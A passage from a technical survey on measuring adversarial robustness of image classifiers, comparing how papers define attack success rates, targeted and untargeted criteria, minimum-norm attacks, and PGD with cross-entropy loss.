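The success rate on clean-correct inputs is the boundary error divided by 1 minus the natural error. The prediction-change rate is the boundary error plus the share of all inputs that are misclassified and lie near the boundary.

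Zhang and colleagues built a training method, TRADES, that minimises a smooth substitute for each part of this decomposition. The natural-error term compares the model's output on the original input with the correct label, and the boundary-error term compares its outputs on the altered and original inputs. TRADES thus combines a correct-label rule with a prediction-change rule, and a parameter λ sets the balance between them.

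Their example shows why the balance matters. Like the two-point example of Suggala and colleagues, it compares the correct rule with a constant one, but on an interval divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The correct rule has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 100%, while the constant rule has a natural error of 50% and a boundary error of 0. Training leads to the correct rule when λ is very large and to the constant rule when it is very small. The perturbations in this example change the correct answer, contrary to the assumption behind the rates above.

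### How papers from 2025 and 2026 count

Recent papers disagree about the inputs to include, and most of them call the result an attack success rate.

Several papers divide by the number of all test inputs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, attack systems that identify wireless devices by small distortions in their signals. Their success rate is the number of signals whose predicted device is wrong under attack, divided by the number of all test signals. This equals 1 − r, so signals that the system already misidentified add to the success rate. Ma, Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier study because its system was only 61% accurate before any attack. By their formula, an attacker who changed nothing would have a success rate of 39% against that system.

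*TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular data, also divides by all inputs, as does *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a paper about the reliability of robustness tests. Both formulas contain a slip as printed. The one in *TabAttackBench* compares the label with the altered input itself instead of the model's prediction for that input. The one in *Evaluating the Evaluators* applies the model to the original input instead of the altered one, so taken literally it would count only inputs that the model got wrong before the attack. The intended meaning is clear in both cases, but code that copies either formula as printed won't compute the intended rate.

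Other papers, including *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* and one by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, count only inputs that the model got right before the attack. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) alter only the soundtrack of videos that a model has to answer questions about. They divide the number of correct answers that became wrong by the number that were correct before the attack. One of their attacks succeeded on 56.2% of these initially correct answers. Robust accuracy would then be about 35% if the model had initially answered 80% of the questions correctly, but about 22% if it had answered half of them correctly.

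Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulate metal reflectors placed on and around military vehicles to mislead classifiers of radar images. They also count only clean-correct images, but they call the result a fooling rate and use "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" interchangeably. The fooling rate was first defined, for universal perturbations, as the share of all images whose predicted label changed. In the first example, the fooling rate could be 30% to 50%, the attack success rate 37.5% and the error rate 50%. Confusing the three makes little difference here because the radar classifiers had test accuracies of at least 98.8%. Averaging over classes may matter more. The dataset has between 428 and 1,415 images per class, so an image from the smallest class affects the reported 69.1% about three times as much as one from the largest.

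| Paper | Name of the rate | Inputs counted | Value when a = 80% and r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | success rate | all | 50% |
| *TabAttackBench* | attack success rate | all | 50% |
| Cinà and colleagues, *Evaluating the Evaluators* | attack success rate | all | 50% |
| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | attack success rate | clean-correct | 37.5% |
| *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* | attack success rate | clean-correct | 37.5% |
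| Hussain and colleagues | attack success rate | clean-correct | 37.5% |
| Lemeire and colleagues | fooling rate | clean-correct, averaged over classes | 37.5% if all classes have the same rate |

Some papers don't fit clearly into either group. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) divides successful attacks by attempted attacks and lists skipped emails separately. This equals the clean-correct rate only if the skipped emails are exactly those the classifier got wrong before the attack. The paper also defines accuracy under attack over all inputs and post-attack accuracy over perturbed inputs only. If the evaluator skipped the 200 misclassified inputs in the first example, accuracy under attack would be 50% and post-attack accuracy would be 62.5%.

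*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) calls an attack successful if the predicted class changes while the correct label stays the same, but it measures robust accuracy against the correct label. An attack that changes one wrong prediction to another therefore counts as a success but does not lower robust accuracy. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) instead defines "attack success rate" as the share of inputs that the model assigns to a chosen target class.

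### Fixing the budget or fixing the success

All the rates so far depend on a perturbation budget, ε. An evaluator can instead find the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each input. Minimum-norm attacks search for this perturbation, whereas fixed-budget attacks search for the one that causes the worst error within ε.

A list of the smallest successful perturbation for each input gives the success rate at any budget ε, which is the share of inputs whose perturbation is no larger than ε. Such a list is usually summarized by its median, the budget at which half the attacks succeed. The median, like the rates, depends on which inputs are counted. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind *Evaluating the Evaluators*, includes inputs that the model already misclassifies and assigns them a perturbation size of zero. With a = 80% and r = 50%, the median over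 all inputs is then about equal to the tested budget. The median over clean-correct inputs is larger, because only 37.5% of them fall within the budget.

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) used both kinds of figure to test a new family of attacks. For L∞, it fixed a budget and reported the remaining accuracy. For the other distances, it reported the median perturbation size. Against an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, the new L∞ attack left an accuracy of 49.1%, compared with 60.1% for projected gradient descent (PGD), then the standard attack. The new L2 attack produced perturbations with a median size of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for the attack by Carlini and Wagner.

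Each network was given its own L∞ budget, chosen so that the best attack would leave an accuracy of roughly 50%. This makes differences between attacks visible, since all attacks look alike when accuracy is near zero or near its clean value. However, the accuracies can't be used to compare networks, because the budgets differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best attack left 49.1% accuracy for the defended MNIST network at a budget of 0.33, and 37.0% for an undefended ImageNet network at a budget of only 0.0006.

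Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fix the success rate at 90% and report the mean squared change per pixel value needed to reach it. For one defended network trained on photographs of vegetable seeds, the required change fell from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ with images of 64 by 64 pixels to 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ with images of 400 by 400. On the 0 to 255 scale, these are typical changes of about 6.6 and 1.2. A 90% threshold gives more information than a median about the inputs that are hard to attack.

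With no limit on size, a success rate of 100% is no achievement, because the attacker can substitute an image of another class. Well before that, an L∞ budget of 0.5 allows the attacker to turn every image into the same grey square, on which no model can do better than guess. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the size of the perturbation for unlimited attacks, and using the success rate only as a check. If an unlimited attack falls short of 100%, someone has probably applied it incorrectly. (A constant model is an exception.)

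AttackBench's results show that an attack's success rate reveals little when perturbation size is unlimited. Two attacks that try to alter as few pixels as possible, σ-zero and PGD-ℓ0, both succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images. On a score from 0 to 100% that rewards small perturbations, σ-zero got 98.4% and PGD-ℓ0 got 66.7%. The unlimited rate was still useful for detecting a problem with the Foolbox version of the attack by Brendel and colleagues, which succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images. Other attacks reached 100% on the same networks, so the low rate was due to the attack as run rather than the networks' robustness.

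### Two attacks whose order depends on the budget

Two attacks, P and Q, run on the same ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly. The table gives the size of the smallest successful perturbation each attack finds, or a dash if it finds none.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | – | – | – | – |
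| Attack Q | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

At a budget of 2, P succeeds on five images and Q on one. At a budget of 4, both succeed on six, and at 6, Q succeeds on all ten while P still succeeds on six. P has the smaller median, 2.5 against 4, but only Q reaches a 90% success rate. Either attack can therefore look better in a paper that reports a single budget, depending on which budget it reports.

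A curve of robust accuracy against budget avoids this by showing all budgets at once. It starts at the clean accuracy, where the budget is zero, and falls as the budget grows. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting it partly because it exposes mistakes in the attack. A larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does, so an attack that succeeds less often at a larger budget is not working properly. The curves for two models can also cross. Model A's accuracy is 20 points higher than model B's at zero budget but only 5 points higher at the tested budget, so B may be more accurate at a larger one.

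*Evaluating the Evaluators* reports on a large comparison of such curves. Using AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of attacks against nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per input. For every input, they kept the smallest successful perturbation that any implementation had found. These minima form the curve of an imaginary best attack. The "optimality" of a real attack on one network is

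(aε₀ − area under its curve) / (aε₀ − area under the best curve)

where a is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack leaves no correct predictions. The areas run from 0 to ε₀. The score is 1 for an attack that matches the best curve everywhere and 0 for one that breaks no correct prediction within ε₀. An attack's overall score is its average over the networks.

In the ten-image example, a is 1 and ε₀ is 5. The area under a curve is the average perturbation size, with failures and anything above 5 counted as 5. This area is 3.1 for P, 4.0 for Q and 2.5 for the best curve, so P scores (5 − 3.1)/(5 − 2.5), or 76%, and Q scores (5 − 4.0)/(5 − 2.5), or 40%. P scores higher even though it never breaks four of the images. Similarly, on ImageNet, the attack VFGA succeeded on only 63.6% of images at any perturbation size but scored 71.2%. PDPGD scored 53.6% but succeeded on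 100% of images, so someone who needs to break every image would still choose it.

The main finding was that the same attack can perform very differently between implementations. For L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, APGD, a version of PGD, scored 90.9% in its original implementation and 26% in ART, a widely used library. ART restarted the attack five times by default instead of once, which used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. For L2 attacks on ImageNet, the original did worse, scoring 36.2% compared with 95.9% in another library.

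An evaluator who picked the weaker version would report a higher robust accuracy for the same model. The scores are relative to the attacks in the benchmark, so adding a better attack would lower them.

### An input is lost if any attack succeeds

At a budget of 3, P breaks six of the ten images and Q breaks three. Reporting only P, the stronger attack, gives a robust accuracy of 40%. But Q breaks images 7 and 8, on which P fails, so an attacker who tries both breaks eight images, and the model's robust accuracy is at most 20%.

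The lower figure is correct because robust accuracy counts an input as safe only if no permitted perturbation makes the model wrong, so one successful attack is enough to count it as unsafe. The evaluator should therefore take the worst outcome for each input and then average over inputs, as AutoAttack does with its sequence of four attacks. Averaging over inputs for each attack first, and then taking the lowest average, gives a robust accuracy that is the same or higher.

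The order can also change which of two defences looks better. Suppose both have perfect clean accuracy. Against the first defence, one attack succeeds on 25% of inputs and another succeeds on a different 25%. Against the second, both attacks succeed on the same 30%. The first defence has higher robust accuracy under the strongest single attack (75% compared with 70%), but lower robust accuracy when results are combined input by input, so that a success by either attack counts (50% compared with 70%). Carlini and colleagues recommend the input-by-input count partly to avoid claims that each defence is better against a different attack, though they note that the strongest single attack often gives a very close result in practice. All the attacks must respect the same threat model, since a success outside the stated budget does not count against the defence.

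This rule assumes that the attacker can choose a separate perturbation for each input. Lemeire and colleagues study an attacker who places the reflectors once, before knowing the radar's viewing angle. Picking the best of several arrangements for each image would assume that the attacker could move the reflectors between images. The same problem applies to Hussain and colleagues, who use one sound for many videos. In such cases, the evaluator should average the results over inputs for each arrangement or sound, then choose the most damaging one.

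Even when evaluators can choose any attack for each input, robust accuracy depends on how many attempts they allow. Another attack or random restart can lower robust accuracy but never raise it, so results from attack suites of different sizes are not comparable. The same problem arises when evaluators sample a language model's answers repeatedly.

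## Requiring a chosen target class

The rates in the previous section count any changed or wrong label as a success, but some attackers need a particular label. *Adversarial Examples* illustrates the difference with face recognition. An attacker who wants to evade a camera succeeds if the system identifies them as anybody else ("dodging"), while one who wants to pass as an authorised user needs the system to output that user's identity ("impersonation").

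Target-class success, h(x') = t, is the rule for impersonation, with t fixed before the search.

### One class or any class

If t differs from h(x), an attack that reaches t also changes the prediction. A single attack can change the prediction without reaching t, as when the target was "school bus" but the tabby photograph became "Egyptian cat". Among all permitted perturbations, at least one changes the prediction exactly when some class other than h(x) is reachable, and at least one causes an error exactly when some class other than the correct label y is reachable. With only two classes, there is only one other class to target, so targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent.

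Requiring a target class strengthens a claim that an attack works and weakens a claim that a defence works. An attacker who can reach any chosen class can also cause an error, but a model that never outputs the chosen class may still output some other wrong class every time. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) make this point in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* about a defence whose developers had claimed robustness only to targeted attacks.

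The possible gap grows with the number of classes. Suppose there are K classes and the evaluator draws t at random from the K − 1 wrong ones. Let N(x) be the number of wrong classes that an attacker can reach from x within the budget. Then

random-target success rate = average of N(x) / (K − 1)

error under untargeted attack = share of inputs with N(x) ≥ 1

With K classes and a random-target success rate of s, the robust error is at least s and at most (K − 1)s, capped at 100%. With two classes, the rates are equal. With ten classes, a random-target success rate of 5% is compatible with any robust error from 5% to 45%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a success rate of 0.5% is compatible with any robust error from 0.5% to 100%, so it gives almost no information about robust accuracy.

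### Easiest, random and hardest targets

Carlini and Wagner choose targets in three ways. In the average case, they draw the target at random from the incorrect labels. In the best case for the attacker, they attack every incorrect class and keep the one that was easiest to reach, and in the worst case they keep the hardest. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations found by their own attack, which reached the target every time.

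| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The hardest target class needs about twice as much perturbation as the easiest on MNIST, three times as much on CIFAR-10 and seven times as much on ImageNet. The true ratio on ImageNet is probably larger, because Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 random classes per image to save time, and a sample of that size has about a one in ten chance of including the easiest class.

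The best case is the same problem as the untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner omit untargeted attacks from their paper because they consider such attacks a more efficient but often less accurate way of solving this problem.

A weak attack is much more sensitive to the choice of target. On the same ImageNet network, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, the single-step fast gradient sign method succeeded on 100% of images with the easiest target, 2% with a random one and 0% with the hardest. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 99%, 51% and 1%. A reader who sees only the 2% success rate could easily mistake the network for a robust one.

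The choice of target class can also change which model appears more robust. Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a tabby. Making model A output "Egyptian cat", "lynx" or "school bus" requires perturbations of size 2, 3 or 10, respectively. For model B, the sizes are 4, 5 and 6. Model B is more robust when the attacker uses the easiest target (4 against 2), but model A is more robust when the attacker uses the hardest (10 against 6). If the target is chosen at random, the average size is 5 for both models.

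### Near-synonyms on ImageNet

For several years, researchers preferred random targets for attacks on ImageNet. An influential source for the practice was *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which defeated six of nine recently published defences completely and one partially. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they gave each of 1,000 images a random target class and reported the attack's success rate alongside the model's accuracy. They used targets there because many ImageNet classes are closely related, so getting a model to call a German shepherd a Doberman may not mean much.

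Ozbulak and colleagues count 130 canine classes among the 1,000. A randomly chosen target for a photograph of a dog is therefore another canine only about 13% of the time, so the attacker usually has to make the model predict a quite different class.

Ozbulak and colleagues found that half of the altered felines were classified as other felines. Of the 53,294 successful alterations of canine photographs, 84.6% were classified as another canine class. For birds, which had only 59 classes, the share was 71.4%. One of the two attacks could change each pixel value by up to 38/255, more than nine times RobustBench's budget for ImageNet, so a large budget alone did not ensure that images were assigned to distant classes. However, these were transferred attacks, and an untargeted attack directly on a model might produce a different mix.

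Some untargeted attacks concentrate their errors on a few classes. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an attack that runs images through a small convolutional filter, optimised on 1,000 examples. At a distortion equivalent to a typical change of about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, 39.1% of its successes against a ResNet, a common type of image network, were labelled "window screen". At about 25, the most common label was "swing", with 20.1%. An even spread would give each class 0.1%. Few of these wrong labels are close in meaning to the correct ones, presumably because the filter adds a texture that the network associates with meshes and bars.

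An untargeted success on ImageNet can be trivial or absurd depending on the attack, and you can't tell which from the success rate alone. Choosing a random target class removes most of the trivial successes. But Athalye and colleagues recommended random targets for evaluating attacks, and added that for a defender the harder task is to show robustness to untargeted attacks. Getting a model to mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman may be weak evidence of a strong attack, but the model has still made an error.

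### Two counts from the same attacks

In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) ran five attacks on three ImageNet networks and measured both the fooling rate (any change of label) and the target success rate on the same altered images. They object to random targets and to the common alternative of targeting the class the model finds least likely, because the least likely class varies with the model and the image for reasons that are hard to explain. They instead used language models to measure the similarity between class names, and built a fixed table of the most and least similar counterpart for each class.

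These results are for one network, ResNet50V2, with target classes chosen using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. PGD and MIM take many gradient steps, the fast gradient method takes one, and SPSA estimates the gradient from random probes.

| Attack | Most similar target: label changed | Most similar target: target reached | Least similar target: label changed | Least similar target: target reached |
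|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 26% | 26% | 1% | 1% |
| Fast gradient | 90% | 12% | 92% | 0% |
| SPSA | 94% | 23% | 93% | 0% |
| MIM | 98% | 94% | 98% | 80% |
| PGD | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

The criterion and the choice of target hardly affect PGD's success rate, but the fast gradient method can succeed nearly always under one criterion and never under the other. The criterion also changes how the attacks rank. With similar targets, the fast gradient method has a much higher fooling rate than Carlini and Wagner's attack (90% against 26%) but a much lower target success rate (12% against 26%).

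The two rates are equal for Carlini and Wagner's attack, probably because the attack returns an altered image only when it has reached the target. Its low figures are more likely due to the settings than the method, since Carlini and Wagner used it to reach every target on ImageNet.

In a few other cells of the results, target success is slightly higher than the fooling rate, for example 28% against 27%. This would be impossible if t always differed from h(x). It can happen when the model had already mistaken the original for the target class, so that the attack "reaches" the target without changing anything. All the cases involve the most similar targets, which are the classes a model is likeliest to confuse with the right one. (The printed formula for target success counts the images that miss the target, but the results clearly use the intended definition.)

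### Six networks and two budgets

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, give a clear ImageNet example of how far the untargeted and targeted criteria can diverge. They tested ResNet-152 networks on the first 1,000 test images. Their untargeted attack raises the score of the currently highest-scoring wrong class relative to the correct class, and they report the remaining accuracy. Their random-target attack raises the score of one fixed wrong class, and they report how often the network outputs that class. Both attacks took 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

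Each row is a separate network, and the networks differ in how they were made robust. Adversarial training, the standard method, trains the network on altered images. Feature denoising adds blocks that smooth the network's internal signals. Local linearity regularisation, which Qin and colleagues propose, penalises sharp curvature in the network's loss around the training images.

| Network | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Random-target success |
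|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Feature denoising | 4/255 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| Local linearity | 4/255 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| Feature denoising | 16/255 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Local linearity | 16/255 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

The adversarially trained network at 4/255 classified 692 of the 1,000 images correctly before the attack and 397 under the untargeted attack. The random-target attack reached its target on five images. Reading that second result as "99.5% robust" would be misleading, because the network was wrong on 603 images under the untargeted attack.

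Under the formula for N(x), a random-target success rate of 0.5% means that the attack can reach about 5 of the 999 wrong classes from an average image. Five successes are too few for a precise estimate, and the true average could be anything from about 2 to 12 classes. Any average in that range is what one would expect if most errors at this budget go to a handful of similar classes.

At 16/255, the 40% success rate corresponds to about 400 reachable classes. From 4/255 to 16/255, the error under untargeted attack rises about 1.5-fold, from 60.3% to 93.7%, while random-target success rises eightyfold. Part of the change may come from the use of different networks at the two budgets.

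Each measure is informative only at some perturbation budgets. At 4/255, random-target success doesn't distinguish the three networks, although the one trained for local linearity keeps at least seven points more untargeted accuracy than the others. At 16/255, untargeted accuracy is close to zero for all three and target success can vary more, which may be why Qin and colleagues call it especially important at that budget.

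The two measures can also rank networks differently. Qin and colleagues trained another network at 4/255 with part of their method removed. It kept 41.3% accuracy under untargeted attack, slightly more than the adversarially trained network's 39.7%, but the random-target attack succeeded on it almost four times as often (1.9% against 0.5%). On 1,000 images, a 1.6-point lead in accuracy could be chance, so this is only a hint of a reversal.

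Qin and colleagues suspected that 16/255, then the usual budget for ImageNet, was too large, and called for a debate about what robustness on ImageNet should mean. In the attacked images, they saw what seemed to be parts of objects from other classes on top of the original. In a photograph of a bobsled, the attack had removed the kerb beside the track and drawn faint pictures on the white background. They inspected the images themselves but did not ask other people to label them, so it remains unclear how many of the 40% of target successes had become pictures of the target. If many had, the objection to robust accuracy when a perturbation changes the correct answer would also apply to target success at this budget.

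### Aiming at one class and counting them all

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) combines a targeted search with an untargeted success criterion. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, Xie, Wu and colleagues drew a random target class t and ran PGD to search for an x' with h(x') = t. They counted the attack as successful whenever the network failed to give the correct label, h(x') ≠ y, even if it did not predict t.

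A model's error rate under a targeted attack is at least as high as the attack's target success rate, because images classified as neither the true class nor the target are errors too. It can't be higher than the error rate under the best possible untargeted attack, which can use whichever wrong class is nearest. Accuracy under a targeted attack is therefore an optimistic estimate of robust accuracy. A comparison with Qin and colleagues' tests of the same published networks suggests it may be very optimistic.

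| Measure at 16/255 | Without denoising blocks | With denoising blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under targeted attack (Xie and colleagues) | 39.2% | 42.6% |
| Accuracy under untargeted attack (Qin and colleagues) | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Random-target success (Qin and colleagues) | 40.0% | 38.0% |

The first row comes from a different attack and a larger set of images, so the criterion doesn't account for the whole gap. The images probably explain little of it, because the two studies' accuracies without an attack are within two points of each other. The attacks are harder to compare. Xie and colleagues ran as many as 2,000 steps and saw little further gain after 1,000, while Qin and colleagues ran 200 steps but from 20 starting points. Still, it would be surprising if extra starting points alone reduced the accuracy from about 40% to 7%. The criterion probably contributes too, because an attack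 on a photo of a dog that aims only for "school bus" can easily miss a similar breed.

The hybrid also gives up the main advantage of random targets. If an attack pushes a German shepherd towards "school bus" and the network predicts "Doberman", the hybrid counts an error. It therefore counts confusions between near-synonyms again, though only when the attack produces them by accident. The denoising blocks do better on all three measures. Their lead is 3.4 points on Xie and colleagues' 50,000 images, but only 1.2 points under the untargeted attack on 1,000 images, which is too small to be sure of.

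### Adversarial logit pairing

Xie and colleagues took their protocol partly from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Logit pairing is adversarial training with an added penalty when the network's scores for an image differ from its scores for the altered version. At 16/255 on ImageNet, the method reportedly had 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 3.9% for the same training without the penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

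These accuracies were all measured under targeted attacks, aimed either at a random class or at the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Kannan and colleagues justified this by citing Athalye and colleagues' advice about similar dog breeds, and they also used targeted attacks for training. Engstrom and colleagues, one of whom had co-written that advice, replied that it did not apply to adversarial training or to showing that a defence is secure.

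Engstrom and colleagues then attacked the network that Kannan and colleagues had released, using the same budget and random targets. The network's accuracy fell to 0.6%, and it output the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of images. It must have assigned the remaining 0.8% to other wrong classes. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

The inflated 27.9% accuracy seems to come from a weaker search rather than the targeted criterion, because the 0.6% was also measured under targeted attack. Switching to an untargeted attack lowered accuracy by only another half a percentage point. With a strong enough search, nearly every image could be made to be classified as nearly any class, so the choice between targeted and untargeted success made little difference.

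The two evaluations differed in the length of the search. Kannan and colleagues report using at most 10 steps. When Engstrom and colleagues ran the released evaluation code, raising the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 was enough to reduce the accuracy significantly, and their own version of PGD ran for up to 1,000. Their plots of the loss around individual images show a bumpier surface for the paired network than for an ordinary one. Gradient steps took longer to cross this surface but still crossed it. The defence had slowed the attack, which can look like robustness in a test with few steps.

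In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures may therefore come from different networks, so outsiders could not tell how much of the difference was due to the longer search. The comparison between 20 and 100 steps avoids this problem because it used the same network and code. It shows that the released network's apparent robustness depended on a short search, but not how the unreleased networks would have performed under a longer one.

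RobustBench's ImageNet ranking counts any wrong label within 4/255 as a failure, even if the attack was targeting a particular class. Its scores therefore measure the same kind of robustness as Qin and colleagues' 47% under untargeted attack, which later models have surpassed, but not the kind measured by figures like Kannan and colleagues' 27.9% under targeted attack.

### Some targets are easier than others

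The success rate of a targeted attack depends on which class the attacker chooses, even when the model, attack and budget are fixed. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) showed this in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* with an attack that computes one universal perturbation for each target class. They built the perturbations using only CLIP and public images, without access to the models under attack, and allowed changes of up to 32/255.

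On CIFAR-10, the attack made networks predict "truck" on 98.5% of images, "cat" on 96.3%, "car" on 95.6%, "horse" on 90.6% and "dog" on 90.1%, averaged over seven families of networks. The spread was wider for some families, such as VGG networks, where success ranged from 80.9% for "horse" to 97.5% for "truck". The attack on VGG networks therefore failed over seven times as often for "horse" as for "truck".

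Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found a regular pattern behind such differences. For every target class, the success rate rose with the permitted distortion along a curve shaped much like the untargeted one, but the curve's position depended on the target, and some targets needed substantially larger perturbations. They therefore report both an average over all targets and a worst case. A paper that tests only one target does not show this variation.

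On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues used "hen" as the target, and the presence of similar classes made the attack harder. The perturbation made "hen" the top label on 69.7% of images on average, but put it among the five highest-scoring classes on 95.5%. For the Swin family of networks, the figures were 40.8% and 99.7%. Xu and colleagues point out that ImageNet also has classes such as "partridge", and a perturbation that shifts a model's prediction towards this kind of bird may produce the wrong label.

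*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) uses two criteria for targeted success in one table. The target class must rank first for the model that the attack was built on, but only in the top five for the other models, because top-one success on those was uniformly low. The paper states this difference in the caption. A target ranked first implies a wrong label, but a target in the top five does not, because the model may still rank the correct label first. An attack can therefore count as successful under the looser criterion without changing the prediction.

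Xu and colleagues also tested defended CIFAR-10 models with "ship" as the target, and recorded how often each model output "ship" and how often it still gave the correct label. The two measures rank some defences differently. An ensemble called Adv-SS output "ship" on fewer of the altered images than a model trained with a method called IKL (19.8% against 23.1%), but it also labelled fewer of them correctly (58.7% against 62.2%). With a different target, such as "truck", the IKL model might have output the target class less often than the ensemble.

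## Using the loss to search for attacks and to judge them

The yes-or-no criterion has no useful gradient, so attackers search with a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that should rise as the model gets closer to an error. Whether a high loss also means a successful attack depends on which loss they use.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. With an L∞ budget of ε, it works as follows:

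1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. Do the same for values outside the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

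In symbols, xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y))), where Π is the projection in step 4. Suppose a pixel has an original value of 120, the budget is 8 and the step α is 3. If the random start puts the pixel at 122 and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 125, then 128, then 131, and the projection returns it to 128. A targeted attack instead takes steps that reduce the loss on the target class. The fast gradient sign method is the same procedure with a single step.

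Mądry and colleagues train a network by choosing the parameters θ that minimise the worst-case expected loss:

E[ max L(θ, x', y) over all x' with D(x, x') ≤ ε ]

The attacker seeks the maximum inside the brackets, which PGD approximates. The expectation averages over inputs and their labels. Adversarial training alternates between attacking a batch of images and adjusting θ to lower the loss on the altered images.

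This objective is appealing because a small enough value rules out every permitted attack, including those nobody has tried. But this guarantee requires PGD to come close to the true maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. Their experiment measured cross-entropy, though, and the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy does not always change the predicted label.

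### Two thresholds for cross-entropy

Cross-entropy, the loss from the tabby example, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. If the loss is below ln 2 (about 0.693), then p is above 1/2. Every other class must then have a probability below 1/2, so the prediction is correct.

With K classes, any loss above ln K means the prediction is wrong. At such a loss, the correct class's probability p is below 1/K, so the other classes have an average probability above 1/K and at least one of them is more probable than the correct class. The threshold ln K is 2.303 for ten classes and 6.908 for ImageNet's 1,000.

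A loss between the thresholds does not determine whether the label is correct. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.30 and each other class about 0.078. The loss is 1.20 and the label is correct. If the model instead gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, the loss is lower, at 0.71, but the label is wrong. The altered tabby photograph's loss of 0.93 was also between the thresholds, which are 0.693 and 1.099 for three classes. With two classes, the thresholds coincide and the loss always determines whether the label is correct.

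*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) uses this gap to argue against cross-entropy as an attacker's objective. Suppose an attacker can reach two altered images. On the first, the model gives all the classes nearly the same probability, with the correct class just ahead. On the second, it splits nearly all the probability between the correct class and one wrong class, with the wrong one just ahead. If there are ten classes and the correct class gets a probability of 0.11 on the first image and 0.49 on the second, the losses are 2.21 and 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first image and fails, even with a perfect search. The example proves that this can happen, but not that it happens often with real networks.

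### Mean loss and the error rate

The lower threshold does give a bound on the error rate. Every misclassified input has a loss of at least 0.693, and no input has a negative loss. The sum of the losses is therefore at least 0.693 times the number of errors, and dividing by the number of inputs gives

error rate ≤ mean loss / 0.693

This quantifies the guarantee that Mądry and colleagues describe. If the mean worst-case loss is 0.1, no attack within the budget can push the error rate above 14.4%. An evaluator can't get this guarantee from PGD alone, because PGD may miss the worst case. The mean loss it reaches only limits the error rate on the images it produced.

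The mean loss can be high without any errors. With ten classes, it can be almost 2.303 while every prediction is correct. Ranking attacks by mean loss can therefore put them in the wrong order. Suppose one attack leaves each of ten inputs with a loss of 0.6. The correct class still has a probability of 0.55 for each input, so the attack has no successes. Another attack leaves nine inputs with a loss of 0.05 and one with a loss of 3.0. It has one success, but its mean loss is only 0.345.

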